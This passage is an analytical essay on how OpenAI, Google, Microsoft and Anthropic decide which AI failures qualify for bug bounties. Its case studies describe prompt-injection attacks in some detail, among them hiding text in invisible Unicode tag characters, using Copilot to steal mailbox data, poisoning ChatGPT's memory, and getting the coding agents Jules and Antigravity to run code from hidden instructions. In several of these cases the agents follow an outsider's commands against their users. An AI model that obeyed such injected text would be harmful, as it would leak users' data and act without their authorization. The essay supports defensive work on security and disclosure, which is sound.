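The categories also overlap. An email that makes an assistant leak a file is a prompt injection, which four vendors exclude, but it also gives an outsider unauthorized access to data, which no vendor excludes. Vendors accept failures more consistently when their policies describe the security property an attacker breaks than when the policies name a technique. Piao and colleagues think this is reasonable because a vendor should repair a leak of customer data whether the attacker used a database exploit or a prompt. A finder can take advantage of this pattern by describing the leaked file first and the prompt second.

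Most vendors don't tell finders whether they accept reports of AI failures. Piao and colleagues classify 115 as "silent" because their policies don't address AI failures, and 103 as "restrictive". But 96 of the restrictive vendors have no reporting channel, and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. A silent vendor may still act on a report, but a finder can't know this in advance. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

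Vendors that pay for AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of the 33 bounty programs that publish prices for AI flaws, 20 use the same price list as for other flaws, nine pay more than for most ordinary flaws of the same severity, and four pay less.

### The reasons vendors give

Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI failures. Eight vendors said that the failure had no demonstrable security impact, and seven that the model was behaving as expected. Skyscanner, a travel search company, called some problems "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five vendors said they couldn't reproduce such failures, four that the risk was low, and only two that no patch was possible.

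That last number is surprisingly low, because the best technical argument for excluding a failure is probably that it can't be patched. That argument is also the most awkward to make to customers. A vendor that cites expected behavior doesn't have to admit that anything is wrong with the product. Outsiders also find it harder to check a claim about what the vendor expected than a claim that an attack can't be reproduced.

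No vendor in the study said it excluded a failure because the bounties would cost too much, but a company with that reason would be unlikely to publish it. Google did openly cite its own interests in one case, explaining that it gives model theft high priority because models often contain "sensitive intellectual property".

### Vendors' rules and recorded incidents

The researchers compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. They linked 320 incidents, up to December 2024, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic output accounted for 26% of these incidents and misinformation for 15%, so 41% were about content safety. Only 5% of the vendors accept reports about content safety. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give a lot of attention to model theft and to adversarial examples, which are inputs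 altered to make a model give wrong answers. Model theft and adversarial examples together made up less than a tenth of the incidents.

The gap between 41% and 5% is partly an artifact, so the two percentages aren't a good measure of its size. The 5% is a share of all 264 vendors, most of which never mention AI. By the same method, at most 3% explicitly accept reports of unauthorized data access through AI, because there are only nine such mentions. The gap is still real, because a conventional security policy covers stolen data without mentioning AI but would rarely cover a chatbot that insults people.

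The incident figure is also biased towards failures that make the news, such as a chatbot producing a racist joke. A data leak that the vendor quietly repairs may leave no public trace. The study also doesn't cover internal testing or feedback buttons, which vendors can use to deal with bad content. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least provide a way to report these failures and track the trends, though they don't argue that bounties should cover all of them.

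A more important limit for anyone looking for bias is that the study covers what vendors wrote up to August 2025, not how triagers applied it. The researchers also couldn't see the terms of ten private bounty programs, and private programs have the most interesting rules on jailbreaks.

### OpenAI: two bounties and a reproducibility test

OpenAI originally refused to pay for reports of failures in the model itself. It argued in its bug bounty rules, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that such failures "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and usually require a good deal of research. People could report them through a separate, unpaid channel.

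There was a sound argument against paying a bounty for each successful prompt. An engineer who fixes ordinary code can run the attack again to confirm that it fails. But if OpenAI trains a model to refuse one prompt, a reworded version may still work, so the payments could continue indefinitely.

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose real risks of abuse or harm but may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It accepts attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. It also accepts ways to evade account bans, and model outputs that reveal proprietary information related to the model's reasoning. Staff from the safety and security bounties assess the reports and can move them between the programs.

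OpenAI lists EchoLeak-style attacks under safety, although Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a critical security vulnerability. The difference may be mostly administrative, since OpenAI accepts reports of such attacks and had already accepted ShadowLeak through its ordinary bug bounty.

To qualify, an agent hijacking must work at least 50% of the time, which makes reports easier for triagers to verify. If an attack works half the time, a triager who tries it five times has only a 3% chance of seeing it fail every time. If it works one time in ten, that chance is 59%, and the triager may well reject a valid report. But an attacker who sends the one-in-ten attack to 20 people has an 88% chance of hijacking at least one agent, provided the attempts are independent.

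*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the threshold as far too high because a severe flaw can do great damage even if it rarely works. The essay also quotes a more lenient part of the program's rules, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". A serious but unreliable attack is therefore probably still worth submitting, though the finder has to prove that the result was not a fluke.

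Jailbreaks remain outside OpenAI's public program. According to the essay, OpenAI says disallowed content is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", which is much the same as its original argument. It makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular dangers. In one, it offered selected researchers $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got a model to answer all five of OpenAI's questions about biological risks. The researchers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

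In November 2026, OpenAI raised its security bounty rewards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional one. It applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up recent awards. Unless OpenAI has also raised its safety rewards, finders now have more reason to argue that a borderline report belongs in the security program.

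### Google: whose session is it?

In October 2023, Google published a table of which AI failures people could and couldn't report as bugs. It accepts hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account or belongings, but excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations that users produce in their own sessions. It accepts the extraction of training data if the data is sensitive and not public. It accepts model theft only if the finder extracted a confidential model's exact architecture or weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Google also excludes harmful answers that people can already find online.

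Piao and colleagues quote two reasons Google gave for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". The first reason works well for rude answers but badly for weapon instructions, which endanger people other than the user. Google also doesn't apply it to model theft, which harms Google even though an attacker can attempt it entirely within their own session.

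The 2023 criteria belonged to a program for abuse, which Google distinguishes from security. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google explains that a security loophole requires a fix, whereas "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". Piao and colleagues took the title of their study from that sentence and cite it as an example of how vendors justify excluding content safety, but the sentence introduces a program that pays for reports of abuse risks. Google argues that it should often protect the feature against large-scale exploitation rather than remove it. One of its examples of abuse is a method for flooding a Google Maps listing with fake reviews without detection. Rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337 depending on how likely and damaging the abuse was, though a report that scored low on both earned only a public credit.

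So Google can pay for a failure it considers inherent to a product if the finder demonstrates a general method and Google can add some protection. A further reason is needed to explain why it refuses to pay for jailbreaks.

Google moved its AI reports into a separate reward program in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a vulnerability reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google prefers to get those through the feedback tools in its products, along with details such as the model and the context. The tools give its staff information they need for retraining but don't pay the person who reports the problem.

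SecurityWeek also reports that the new program excludes prompt injections. But the eligible attacks it lists include unauthorized changes to a victim's account and leaks of sensitive information, which are what an attacker would use a prompt injection to do. Google seems to pay for the damage an injection causes but not for the injection itself. A finder can earn up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for extracting sensitive data from one. Bonuses can raise the maximum reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

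A single Google panel now reviews both abuse and security reports and pays the higher of the two possible rewards. Someone who reports a failure therefore no longer loses money by choosing the wrong category, as long as the failure belongs in one of the two.

By October 2025, Google had paid just over $430,000 for AI reports, a small amount next to the over $17 million its reward programs paid out in 2025 alone. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records more than $400,000 in rewards from one invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025. If the $430,000 includes that event, all other AI reports had earned about $30,000 in two years.

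### Microsoft: severity for leaks, none for content

The AI version of Microsoft's bug bar dates from August 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that getting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability by itself but becomes one if the text substantially changes what the model does, for example by making it perform a different task. Reports are out of scope if only the attacker sees the result, and Microsoft asked finders to send these to the product team as feedback, like other non-security bugs.

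In its current rules, Microsoft defines prompt injection by its "specific security impact". The ratings depend mainly on what the attacker obtains and whether the victim has to do anything:

| What the attacker achieves | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Takes another user's data through prompt injection, without a click by the victim | Critical |
| Takes another user's data through prompt injection, with at least one click | Important |
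| Copies a confidential model by querying it | Critical |
| Reconstructs confidential records from the training data | Important |
| Gets the model to reveal another user's confidential input | Important |
| Finds out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extracts the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |
| Gets harmful content from the model | No severity rating |

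The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user types anything. In 2023, Microsoft listed extracting the system prompt as a type of vulnerability and rated it by how confidential the instructions were. Microsoft's current rules exclude it. Microsoft gives no reason in the rules, but a plausible one is that persistent users tend to get the instructions out, since they are part of the model's input whenever it answers, so a developer who relies on their secrecy, for instance by putting a password there, has probably already made a mistake.

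Microsoft's security center, by contrast, now accepts reports on ten of the company's eleven listed categories of content issue, including hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, election falsehoods and hard-to-find information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It sends reports in the eleventh category, child sexual abuse material, to a different channel. Staff decide whether a report is in scope for investigation based on how detailed the answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model.

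Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of content issues "at this stage". This is understandable, because its scale measures what an attacker gains by harming someone else, and it's hard to put a false statement about an election on the same scale as a stolen mailbox. But Microsoft also uses severity to prioritize its work, as it does with Windows flaws. It therefore investigates reported content issues without a published standard for how serious they are or how soon to address them.

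### Anthropic: a price for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty but pays invited researchers for "universal" ones. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that consistently gets around a model's safeguards on a wide range of topics. Anthropic wrote a set of harmful questions and counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a specified number of them. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) noted that the company would accept only repeatable flaws that produced a variety of bad outputs.

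This definition addresses much of OpenAI's original objection. Anthropic paid for general methods, which are much rarer than individual bad answers, of which there is no end, and it could check each method against the same questions. The participants also tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, so its engineers could fix them before any customer depended on them.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the reward to $25,000 and narrowed the subject to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tested the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check conversations against written principles about what the model may discuss. Anthropic needed such safeguards to meet its own safety policy's standard for more capable models, so the bounty served its plans as well as the public. The maximum reward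 had reached $35,000 by 2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Applicants needed relevant experience and had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Until May 2026, Anthropic ran a disclosure program that excluded adversarial testing of its models and "content issues with model prompts and responses" (Anthropic, 2026). It then moved reporting to a public bug bounty, which pays for vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Finders can email reports of these to a separate address.

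Under the new rules, Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. This gives finders some credit for a useful warning, but Anthropic decides whether to document a risk, and it pays very little when it does. Similarly, if a user lets Claude Code, the company's coding agent, edit files without asking and another program then runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible and doesn't consider this a vulnerability.

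### Three failures under four sets of rules

Suppose someone has three reports to send to each company. The first shows how to extract an assistant's system prompt, which contains no passwords or personal data. The second describes a jailbreak that produces detailed instructions for a biological weapon. The third shows how a stranger's email can make the assistant send out one of the user's files.

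| Company | Leaked system prompt | Jailbreak with weapon instructions | Email that steals a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not named, though the safety bounty accepts leaks of proprietary information | Excluded from the public safety bounty; private campaigns on biological risks | Accepted by the safety bounty if it works at least half the time |
| Google | Excluded under the 2023 criteria, which accept only prompts with sensitive information | Excluded from rewards; Google asks for product feedback | Accepted, with up to $15,000 for a flagship product |
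| Microsoft | Not a vulnerability | A content issue, if the information isn't readily available; no severity rating | A vulnerability, critical if the victim doesn't have to click |
| Anthropic | Not named; probably excluded as a model response | Excluded from the public bounty; up to $35,000 for invited researchers if it is universal | Not named; accepted if it counts as a flaw in code |

The companies agree most about the stolen file, although Anthropic's rules leave some doubt because they don't mention prompt injection. A finder could attribute the theft to the code that let the file leave, while a triager could attribute it to the model's response to the email, which would be out of scope. EchoLeak had the same ambiguity. All of these rules leave triagers some discretion, so they don't show how triagers at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have handled actual reports of this kind.

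Anthropic's reward for reporting a jailbreak depends on who reports it. An invited researcher who finds a universal jailbreak for weapon instructions may earn $35,000, while a member of the public who finds the same one can email the company but isn't promised payment. It is reasonable to restrict a program in which people try to extract weapon instructions, and vetting also reduces the number of worthless reports. But the size of the payment shows that Anthropic doesn't consider jailbreaks harmless.

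### Do companies protect their assets or accept what they can repair?

A cynical explanation of these rules is that companies accept reports of failures that threaten their own assets. A more charitable one is that they accept reports of failures they can verify and fix. Many of the rules fit both explanations. Model weights are valuable to the company, and it can easily check whether someone who reports stealing them has them. A single hallucination does the company little direct harm, and nobody can patch it separately from other hallucinations. To tell which explanation is right, we need to look at failures for which the two predict different rules.

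When an injected email makes an AI system leak a file, the stolen file belongs to the user. Google pays up to $15,000 for reports of this kind of attack, and Microsoft gives it the highest severity, which they would have no reason to do if they cared only about their own property. A triager can reproduce the attack, and an engineer can block the route by which the file leaves, even if the model can still be tricked by injected instructions. This favors the charitable explanation that companies accept reports of failures they can reproduce and fix.

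If a company's assets include its reputation, the cynical explanation predicts that companies will accept nearly everything, which they don't. Leaks damage a company's reputation, but so does racist or false output, as the incident database suggests, and most of the vendors that mention hallucination exclude it.

Microsoft's treatment of system prompts also counts against the cynical explanation. System prompts are the company's own text, and it can verify a leak by comparing it with the original, but it can't reliably prevent one. Microsoft removed the extraction of system prompts from its list of vulnerabilities. A company intent on protecting its property would have kept it there. Microsoft may have decided that the prompts weren't worth much, which would weaken the example.

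The best evidence for the cynical explanation is that OpenAI accepts reports of a model revealing proprietary information about its reasoning but excludes jailbreaks. Such a leak appears in the model's output, usually to the user who asked for it, so it is very similar to a jailbreak and presumably about as hard to prevent. Verification might explain part of the difference, since OpenAI can compare the leaked text with its own records, though it could also verify a jailbreak by reading the answer. The more obvious difference is that the leak hurts OpenAI, because competitors could learn from the reasoning.

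Microsoft's severity ratings also suggest some preference for the company's own assets, though not indifference to its users. Microsoft rates copying a confidential model as critical, but making a model reveal another user's confidential input as only important. Both attacks use ordinary queries, and neither is easy to prevent completely. Microsoft could argue that a copied model can't be recovered, while a leaked input may be a single sentence. It also rates theft of users' data through prompt injection as highly as theft of a model, provided that the victim doesn't have to click anything.

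It helps to compare the vendors with a buyer that has less at stake. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that buys reports about other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $15,000 for a model's weights, $2,500 for escaping the restricted environment in which a model runs code, and $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. It has a nominal price of $100 for a system prompt but marks this as not applicable for every model on its list. Mozilla doesn't own these models' weights, yet it values them far above a jailbreak, so a high price for weights isn't proof of a vendor protecting itself. (Mozilla may of course set its prices according to what the vendors care about.)

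0DIN also shows that an outsider can verify jailbreaks and afford to pay for them. Anthropic's private program does the same at a much higher price. These programs weaken the claim that jailbreaks are unsuitable for bounties, at least where the bounty covers general methods and has a clear test. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks remains a fair objection, but Google's abuse program pays for problems that Google can only mitigate.

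On balance, how easily a company can verify and repair a failure explains more of what it accepts and excludes than self-interest does, though self-interest explains some exceptions and perhaps some of the ratings. But self-interest can also affect verification, because a company can make a failure easier to verify. Jailbreaks were a vague category until Anthropic wrote a list of questions and a passing score for safeguards it needed to test for its own plans. Companies could write similar tests for other content failures. Skyscanner, according to Piao and colleagues, gives finders an example query for testing its AI for bias. A company that has never written such a test can truthfully say that it cannot verify the reports.

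## Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT: similar flaws refused and accepted

Similar reports that got different answers are the best evidence of how triagers use their discretion. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each rejected a report about text that misleads an AI assistant, and each has fixed another flaw that began with such text.

### Text that users can't see

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character on a computer, includes "tag" characters that duplicate English letters, digits and punctuation. Microsoft (2026) explains that most programs don't display them, but a language model that receives the raw text can read them and may follow them as instructions. Researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling, after ASCII, an old encoding for English text.

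Viktor Markopoulos tested ASCII smuggling on several assistants for the security company FireTail in 2025. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, published under the name vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting". Hidden text made Gemini tell the recipient that the title was "Meeting. It is optional." It could also replace the description, the meeting link and the organizer. In one test, it changed the organizer to Barack Obama. This worked even if the recipient hadn't accepted the invitation.

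FireTail reported the problem to Google on September 18, 2025, and received a "no action" reply, according to Cyber Security News. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person instead of breaking into a system) and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

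Google's argument for not fixing the flaw is better than the headlines suggested. Anyone who can send an invitation can also lie in visible text, and removing the invisible characters won't stop them. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) warned that the flaw could send users' sensitive information to a stranger, but in the calendar tests it only led Gemini to show the user false information. FireTail sells a service that detects hidden text, so it had a reason to make the problem sound serious.

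Still, a careful user can notice a visible lie. A user who checks the calendar after hearing Gemini's summary will find a different organizer listed there, but may well trust the assistant.

### The Copilot theft of 2024

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an attack that used the same characters in the opposite direction, to carry data out. When the user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot about an email that contained instructions for it, Copilot searched the mailbox for other messages, such as one with login codes, and wrote what it found into a link in invisible characters. The link looked ordinary, but clicking it sent the stolen text to Rehberger's server.

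Rehberger first told Microsoft on January 17, 2024 that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling. The next day Microsoft closed the report as low severity. Rehberger objected that the severity wouldn't be low if the technique were part of a larger attack, but got no response. On February 10 Rehberger sent a new report that demonstrated the theft of sales figures from start to finish, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. By July the attack no longer worked.

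| | Copilot, February 2024 | Gemini, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker's text was | An email | A calendar invitation |
| What the invisible characters hid | Stolen data on its way out | False details on their way in |
| What the attacker achieved | Theft of sales figures and login codes | A false organizer and a link of the attacker's choice |
| What the victim had to do | Ask about the email and click on a link | Ask about the calendar |
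| The vendor's answer | A repair | No action |

These reports differ too much for their different labels to count as evidence of bias. Rehberger took private data out of a mailbox, which Markopoulos didn't do, so a company applying one rule about harm to other users could have accepted Rehberger's report and refused Markopoulos's.

It is fairer to compare Google's reply to FireTail with Microsoft's first reply to Rehberger. Each company had received a report about invisible characters that did not show any data being stolen, and neither wanted to act on it. Microsoft changed its mind within a month because of new technical evidence, before there was any publicity.

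Microsoft disclosed little about its repair, however. Rehberger asked how it worked so that other companies could learn from it, but Microsoft didn't answer. Rehberger could see only that Copilot had stopped displaying links and that prompt injection was still possible. Rehberger's timeline lists no CVE, whereas a year later Microsoft gave one to EchoLeak, another flaw that let attackers steal data by email. EchoLeak was more severe because it didn't require a click, but customers in 2024 might have wanted to know that a stranger's email could have exposed their login codes.

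### Whether Google has changed its answer

According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger told Google on February 22, 2024, long before FireTail's report, that hidden instructions influenced Gemini models. Google accepted this as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. This is consistent with its answer to FireTail, which denied only that the problem was a security bug. But 18 months later the bug was still there and had become worse. Early 2024 models weren't very good at reading the hidden characters, whereas Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, frequently followed the hidden instructions.

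In May 2025 Rehberger sent Google a more serious demonstration using Jules, Google's coding agent, which can work on tasks described in GitHub issues, the public notes in which programmers discuss a project. Rehberger put a harmless request in an issue and hid further instructions after it. Jules added an extra function to the program, compiled it and ran it. The plan Jules displayed contained evidence of the hidden instructions, but Jules approved it automatically.

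This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement, four months later, that the attack "can only result in social engineering". That reasonably described the calendar tests, but not what hidden text could do to Gemini in general. Google could reply that Jules would have followed visible instructions too, so the flaw was that it ran code without asking. But a programmer who read the issue before giving it to Jules could have noticed visible instructions, and would not have seen hidden ones.

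Google doesn't appear to have withdrawn its answer since. In November 2025 it released Antigravity, a programming tool built on Gemini 3. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes Gemini 3 as exceptionally good at following invisible instructions. Rehberger used such instructions to make Antigravity download and run a program.

Five months later, Google's Adam Gavish described the company's defenses in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Gavish (2026) calls injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on", and says Google reproduces publicly disclosed attacks to make sure they don't affect its products and can quickly block new ones by matching patterns in text. FireTail's attack was public by then, and a pattern for it would be easy to write, but Gavish doesn't mention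 ASCII smuggling.

Stripping the tag characters is also easy, and Microsoft recommends doing it before an AI assistant reads any email. When Microsoft first searched for the characters in customers' mail, its detector kept reporting harmless messages that contained the English, Scottish or Welsh flag emoji, which include tag characters. An assistant that discarded every tag character might mistake the Welsh flag for a plain black one, but a filter can make an exception for it. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude already removed the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

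Not all language models share the weakness, either. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in trivia questions and collected 8,308 answers from five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Without hints or tools, the models followed the hidden text at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hints, the rate was between 0% and 11%. The rate reached 98% to 100% in some combinations, but only when Graves gave the model both the tool and information about the encoding, which someone who only sends an email can't do. Graves didn't test Gemini, so the study can't confirm Rehberger's impression of it.

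Some evidence supports Google's position. In the largest known campaign to use tag characters, spammers put them inside words such as "funding" to get past email filters. From February 2026, Microsoft's detector found the characters in more than a million emails on many weekdays. A sample of the messages contained no instructions for an AI.

Attackers can also switch to other invisible characters. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) hid commands in the characters that control how an emoji looks, and Gemini followed them. But FireTail first had to explain the encoding in the visible part of the prompt, so blocking the tag characters would have forced attackers to use a much less convenient method.

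Google probably doesn't simply ignore harm to users, because it has acted on other Gemini flaws. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, by the security company Tenable, describes a prompt injection that leaked a user's location and saved personal details. Google fixed it after Tenable reported it in April 2025. In August, the security company SafeBreach reported an attack in which a message tricked users into approving an action they hadn't understood. *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, explains that the attacker could put the real request in a language the user couldn't read, or in a link that Gemini skipped when reading aloud. Google mitigated this in November. The attack was social engineering, but it could operate devices in the victim's home and change phone numbers in their contacts. The effect on the victim seems to have mattered more to Google than whether the attack relied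 on deception.

So two of the four signs of bias, different labels for the same flaw and a scope that follows who bears the loss, are weak evidence in FireTail's case. Google didn't change its label after the bad press either. Its handling of Antigravity looks more suspicious. Willison quotes someone whose report Google flagged as "intended behavior". Google's public list of "known issues" for Antigravity includes data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Google doesn't pay bounties for anything on the list, although it was working on fixes. If Google was fixing the behavior, "intended" was probably the wrong label. The refusal to pay is easier to defend, since bounty programs don't normally pay for flaws the vendor already knows about. But Google began publishing the list after researchers had started sending reports, so some of them may have learned that Google knew about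 a problem only after reporting it.

The way Google divides its work probably explains more of this history than incentives do. The model's developers could fix the weakness for every product at once, but the harm appears in Calendar, Jules and Antigravity, and each report goes to whoever handles that product. Anderson's distinction between those who guard a system and those who suffer when it fails may therefore apply within a single company.

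### Copilot: what the refused reports lacked

In January 2026 the engineer John Russell announced that Microsoft had closed four reports about Copilot. According to HackingPassion, they included a leak of the system prompt through prompt injection, a way to upload forbidden file types by encoding them differently, and a way to run commands in Copilot's sandbox, the isolated environment where it executes code. Microsoft replied that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

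A week later, on January 13, Microsoft patched the flaw behind Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot devised by the security company Varonis. The victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link with a prompt in its address. Copilot ran the prompt in the victim's account and then took further commands from the attacker's server. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the attacker kept control even after the victim closed the chat, and nobody could tell from the link alone what the attacker was stealing. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) found no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

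None of the flaws Russell reported had a victim. The system prompt belongs to Microsoft, the user had uploaded the forbidden file, and the commands ran in an environment meant for running commands. A way to escape the sandbox or reach another customer's files would have made Russell's case much stronger.

Microsoft's written rules can be checked against these outcomes:

| Report | What the rules imply | What Microsoft did |
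|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters alone, January 2024 | Out of scope if only the attacker sees the result | Closed as low severity |
| Email that steals data after a click, February 2024 | A vulnerability | Repaired |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Critical, because it needs no click | Critical, with a CVE |
| Reprompt, reported August 2025 | Important, because it needs a click | Patched |
| Russell's system prompt leak | Not a vulnerability | Refused |
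| Russell's file upload and sandbox commands | Out of scope without harm to another user | Refused |

Microsoft also accepted SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, which has the identifier CVE-2026-42824.

The rules fit these outcomes well, with two reservations. First, the exclusion of system prompts is newer than Microsoft's 2023 rules, so it predicts the answer to Russell only if Microsoft wrote it before Russell's report arrived. Otherwise it just records the decision. Second, the 2023 rules also covered injections that gave the model a different task, and Rehberger showed in 2024 that a Word document could make Copilot take a new name and act as a scammer. Rehberger thinks vendors deal with this kind of failure by displaying a warning that AI-generated content may be incorrect.

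Microsoft restricted file uploads but declined to treat a way around the restriction as a vulnerability. It handles User Account Control bypasses in Windows the same way. TecnetOne, a security company, says the argument over Russell's reports is about whether such failures are real threats or known limitations of language models. "Limitation" is a doubtful word for at least some of them, since Anthropic's Claude refused all the same methods when Russell tried them, according to HackingPassion. But Claude's refusals don't show that Anthropic would have called such failures vulnerabilities.

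None of the four signs is strong here. Microsoft didn't change the label when Russell went public, and the distinction it made between the Russell and Varonis cases matches a difference in harm to other people.

Microsoft is more open to criticism for how slowly it fixed the flaws than for how it classified them. BeyondMachines dates Varonis's report of Reprompt to August 31, 2025, so the flaw stayed open for four and a half months after Microsoft was told. Varonis reported another set of Copilot flaws, CoSnitch, in December 2025. One of them let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary, and the instructions remained after the user changed their password. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft didn't address CoSnitch until mid-August 2026. TechRadar could only guess at what Microsoft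 had changed.

### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

OpenAI had faced a similar problem two years earlier. In 2024 it added a memory feature to ChatGPT that stores facts about a user and applies them in later conversations. Rehberger found that a hostile document or web page could add false facts to this memory, such as that the user was 102 years old, and reported the problem in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report the same month, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

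In June Rehberger sent a second report with a working attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac. The planted memory instructed ChatGPT to add an invisible image to every answer and put the conversation into the image's web address. Each time the app loaded the image, it sent the user's words and ChatGPT's reply to Rehberger's server. Because the instruction was in the memory, the theft continued in new conversations.

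OpenAI released a fix for the ChatGPT Mac app in September 2024. The company had already limited this kind of leak on the ChatGPT website, so it knew how to build the protection the app lacked. The fix stopped the app from leaking data this way, but untrusted text could still write to ChatGPT's memory, which is the problem Rehberger had reported in May.

The change between May and September was less of a reversal than it looks, because OpenAI had new evidence in June and fixed a different part of the system from the one it had declined to treat as a security problem. It also made the fix before Rehberger published the attack. The best explanation is that OpenAI considered a false memory bad output and a stolen conversation a breach. If so, it underrated the risk of a false memory, because a planted instruction, unlike a false answer, carries over into later conversations, and the user may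 not know it is there.

The second report would probably do much better than the first under OpenAI's current safety bounty. A researcher who could show only a false birthday would still have to explain what harm it caused.

### Must the finder build the whole attack?

Vendors have a good reason to ask for demonstrated impact. Prompt injection is well known, and Rehberger wrote that it has no fix at present, so that "Copilot being vulnerable was no surprise". A report that only shows an assistant following a stranger's instructions gives the vendor little new information. A complete attack also helps engineers see what to change. All three vendors made changes without first solving prompt injection: Microsoft stopped Copilot from displaying links, Google restricted what Gemini's browsing tool could send out, and OpenAI blocked the images.

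The critics complain that finders must do work that the vendor could do with less effort. Microsoft closed Rehberger's first report in one day, and he came back with the full attack 23 days later. Microsoft knew better than any outsider that Copilot could search mailboxes and display links. Under its bug bar for Windows, Microsoft rates a flaw by the worst result an attacker can get by combining it with by-design behavior. Rehberger made the same point in almost the same words when he objected in January 2024.

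The requirement probably also favors security companies over independent finders. Varonis can spend weeks on an attack and recover the cost through publicity. An individual whose first report is rated "low severity" has less reason to continue, so the vendor may never learn what the technique could do. A finished attack also creates more risk than the technique alone, particularly when the repair takes eight months.

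But the best argument against waiting is that an AI flaw can become more severe even if nobody touches it. When Google accepted Rehberger's report in February 2024, Gemini read hidden characters poorly, so a low priority was defensible. Google then improved the model and connected it to calendars and programming tools. An ordinary software flaw may also become more dangerous as the product around it grows, but rarely because the software has become better at following an attacker's instructions.

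It makes sense to require demonstrated impact before awarding a bounty or assigning a CVE, but not before removing a cause that is easy to remove, as tag characters are. Prompt injection as a whole has no such easy fix, and the vendors are right that a report of the technique alone gives them nothing to fix. They could still test each new model against the techniques in the reports they refused. Google has much of what it needs to do this. Gavish describes a central catalog of attacks that the company uses to generate variants and measure whether its defenses stop them.

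## Coding agents and the Model Context Protocol: two disputes of 2026

Harm is easier to demonstrate with a coding agent than with a chatbot, because the agent can run commands and often has access to passwords. On April 15, 2026, two groups of researchers published attacks on such software. Anthropic, Google and GitHub had paid the first group for its reports but hadn't warned their users. The second group had asked Anthropic to change a widely used standard, and Anthropic had replied that the behavior was expected.

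### Comment and Control

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store and discuss code. Outsiders can propose a change to a project (a "pull request") or describe a problem (an "issue"). A GitHub service called Actions can start a program when either happens, and some projects use it to run an AI agent that reviews the change or sorts the issue. The project's maintainers give the agent credentials, such as the key that lets it use a paid model.

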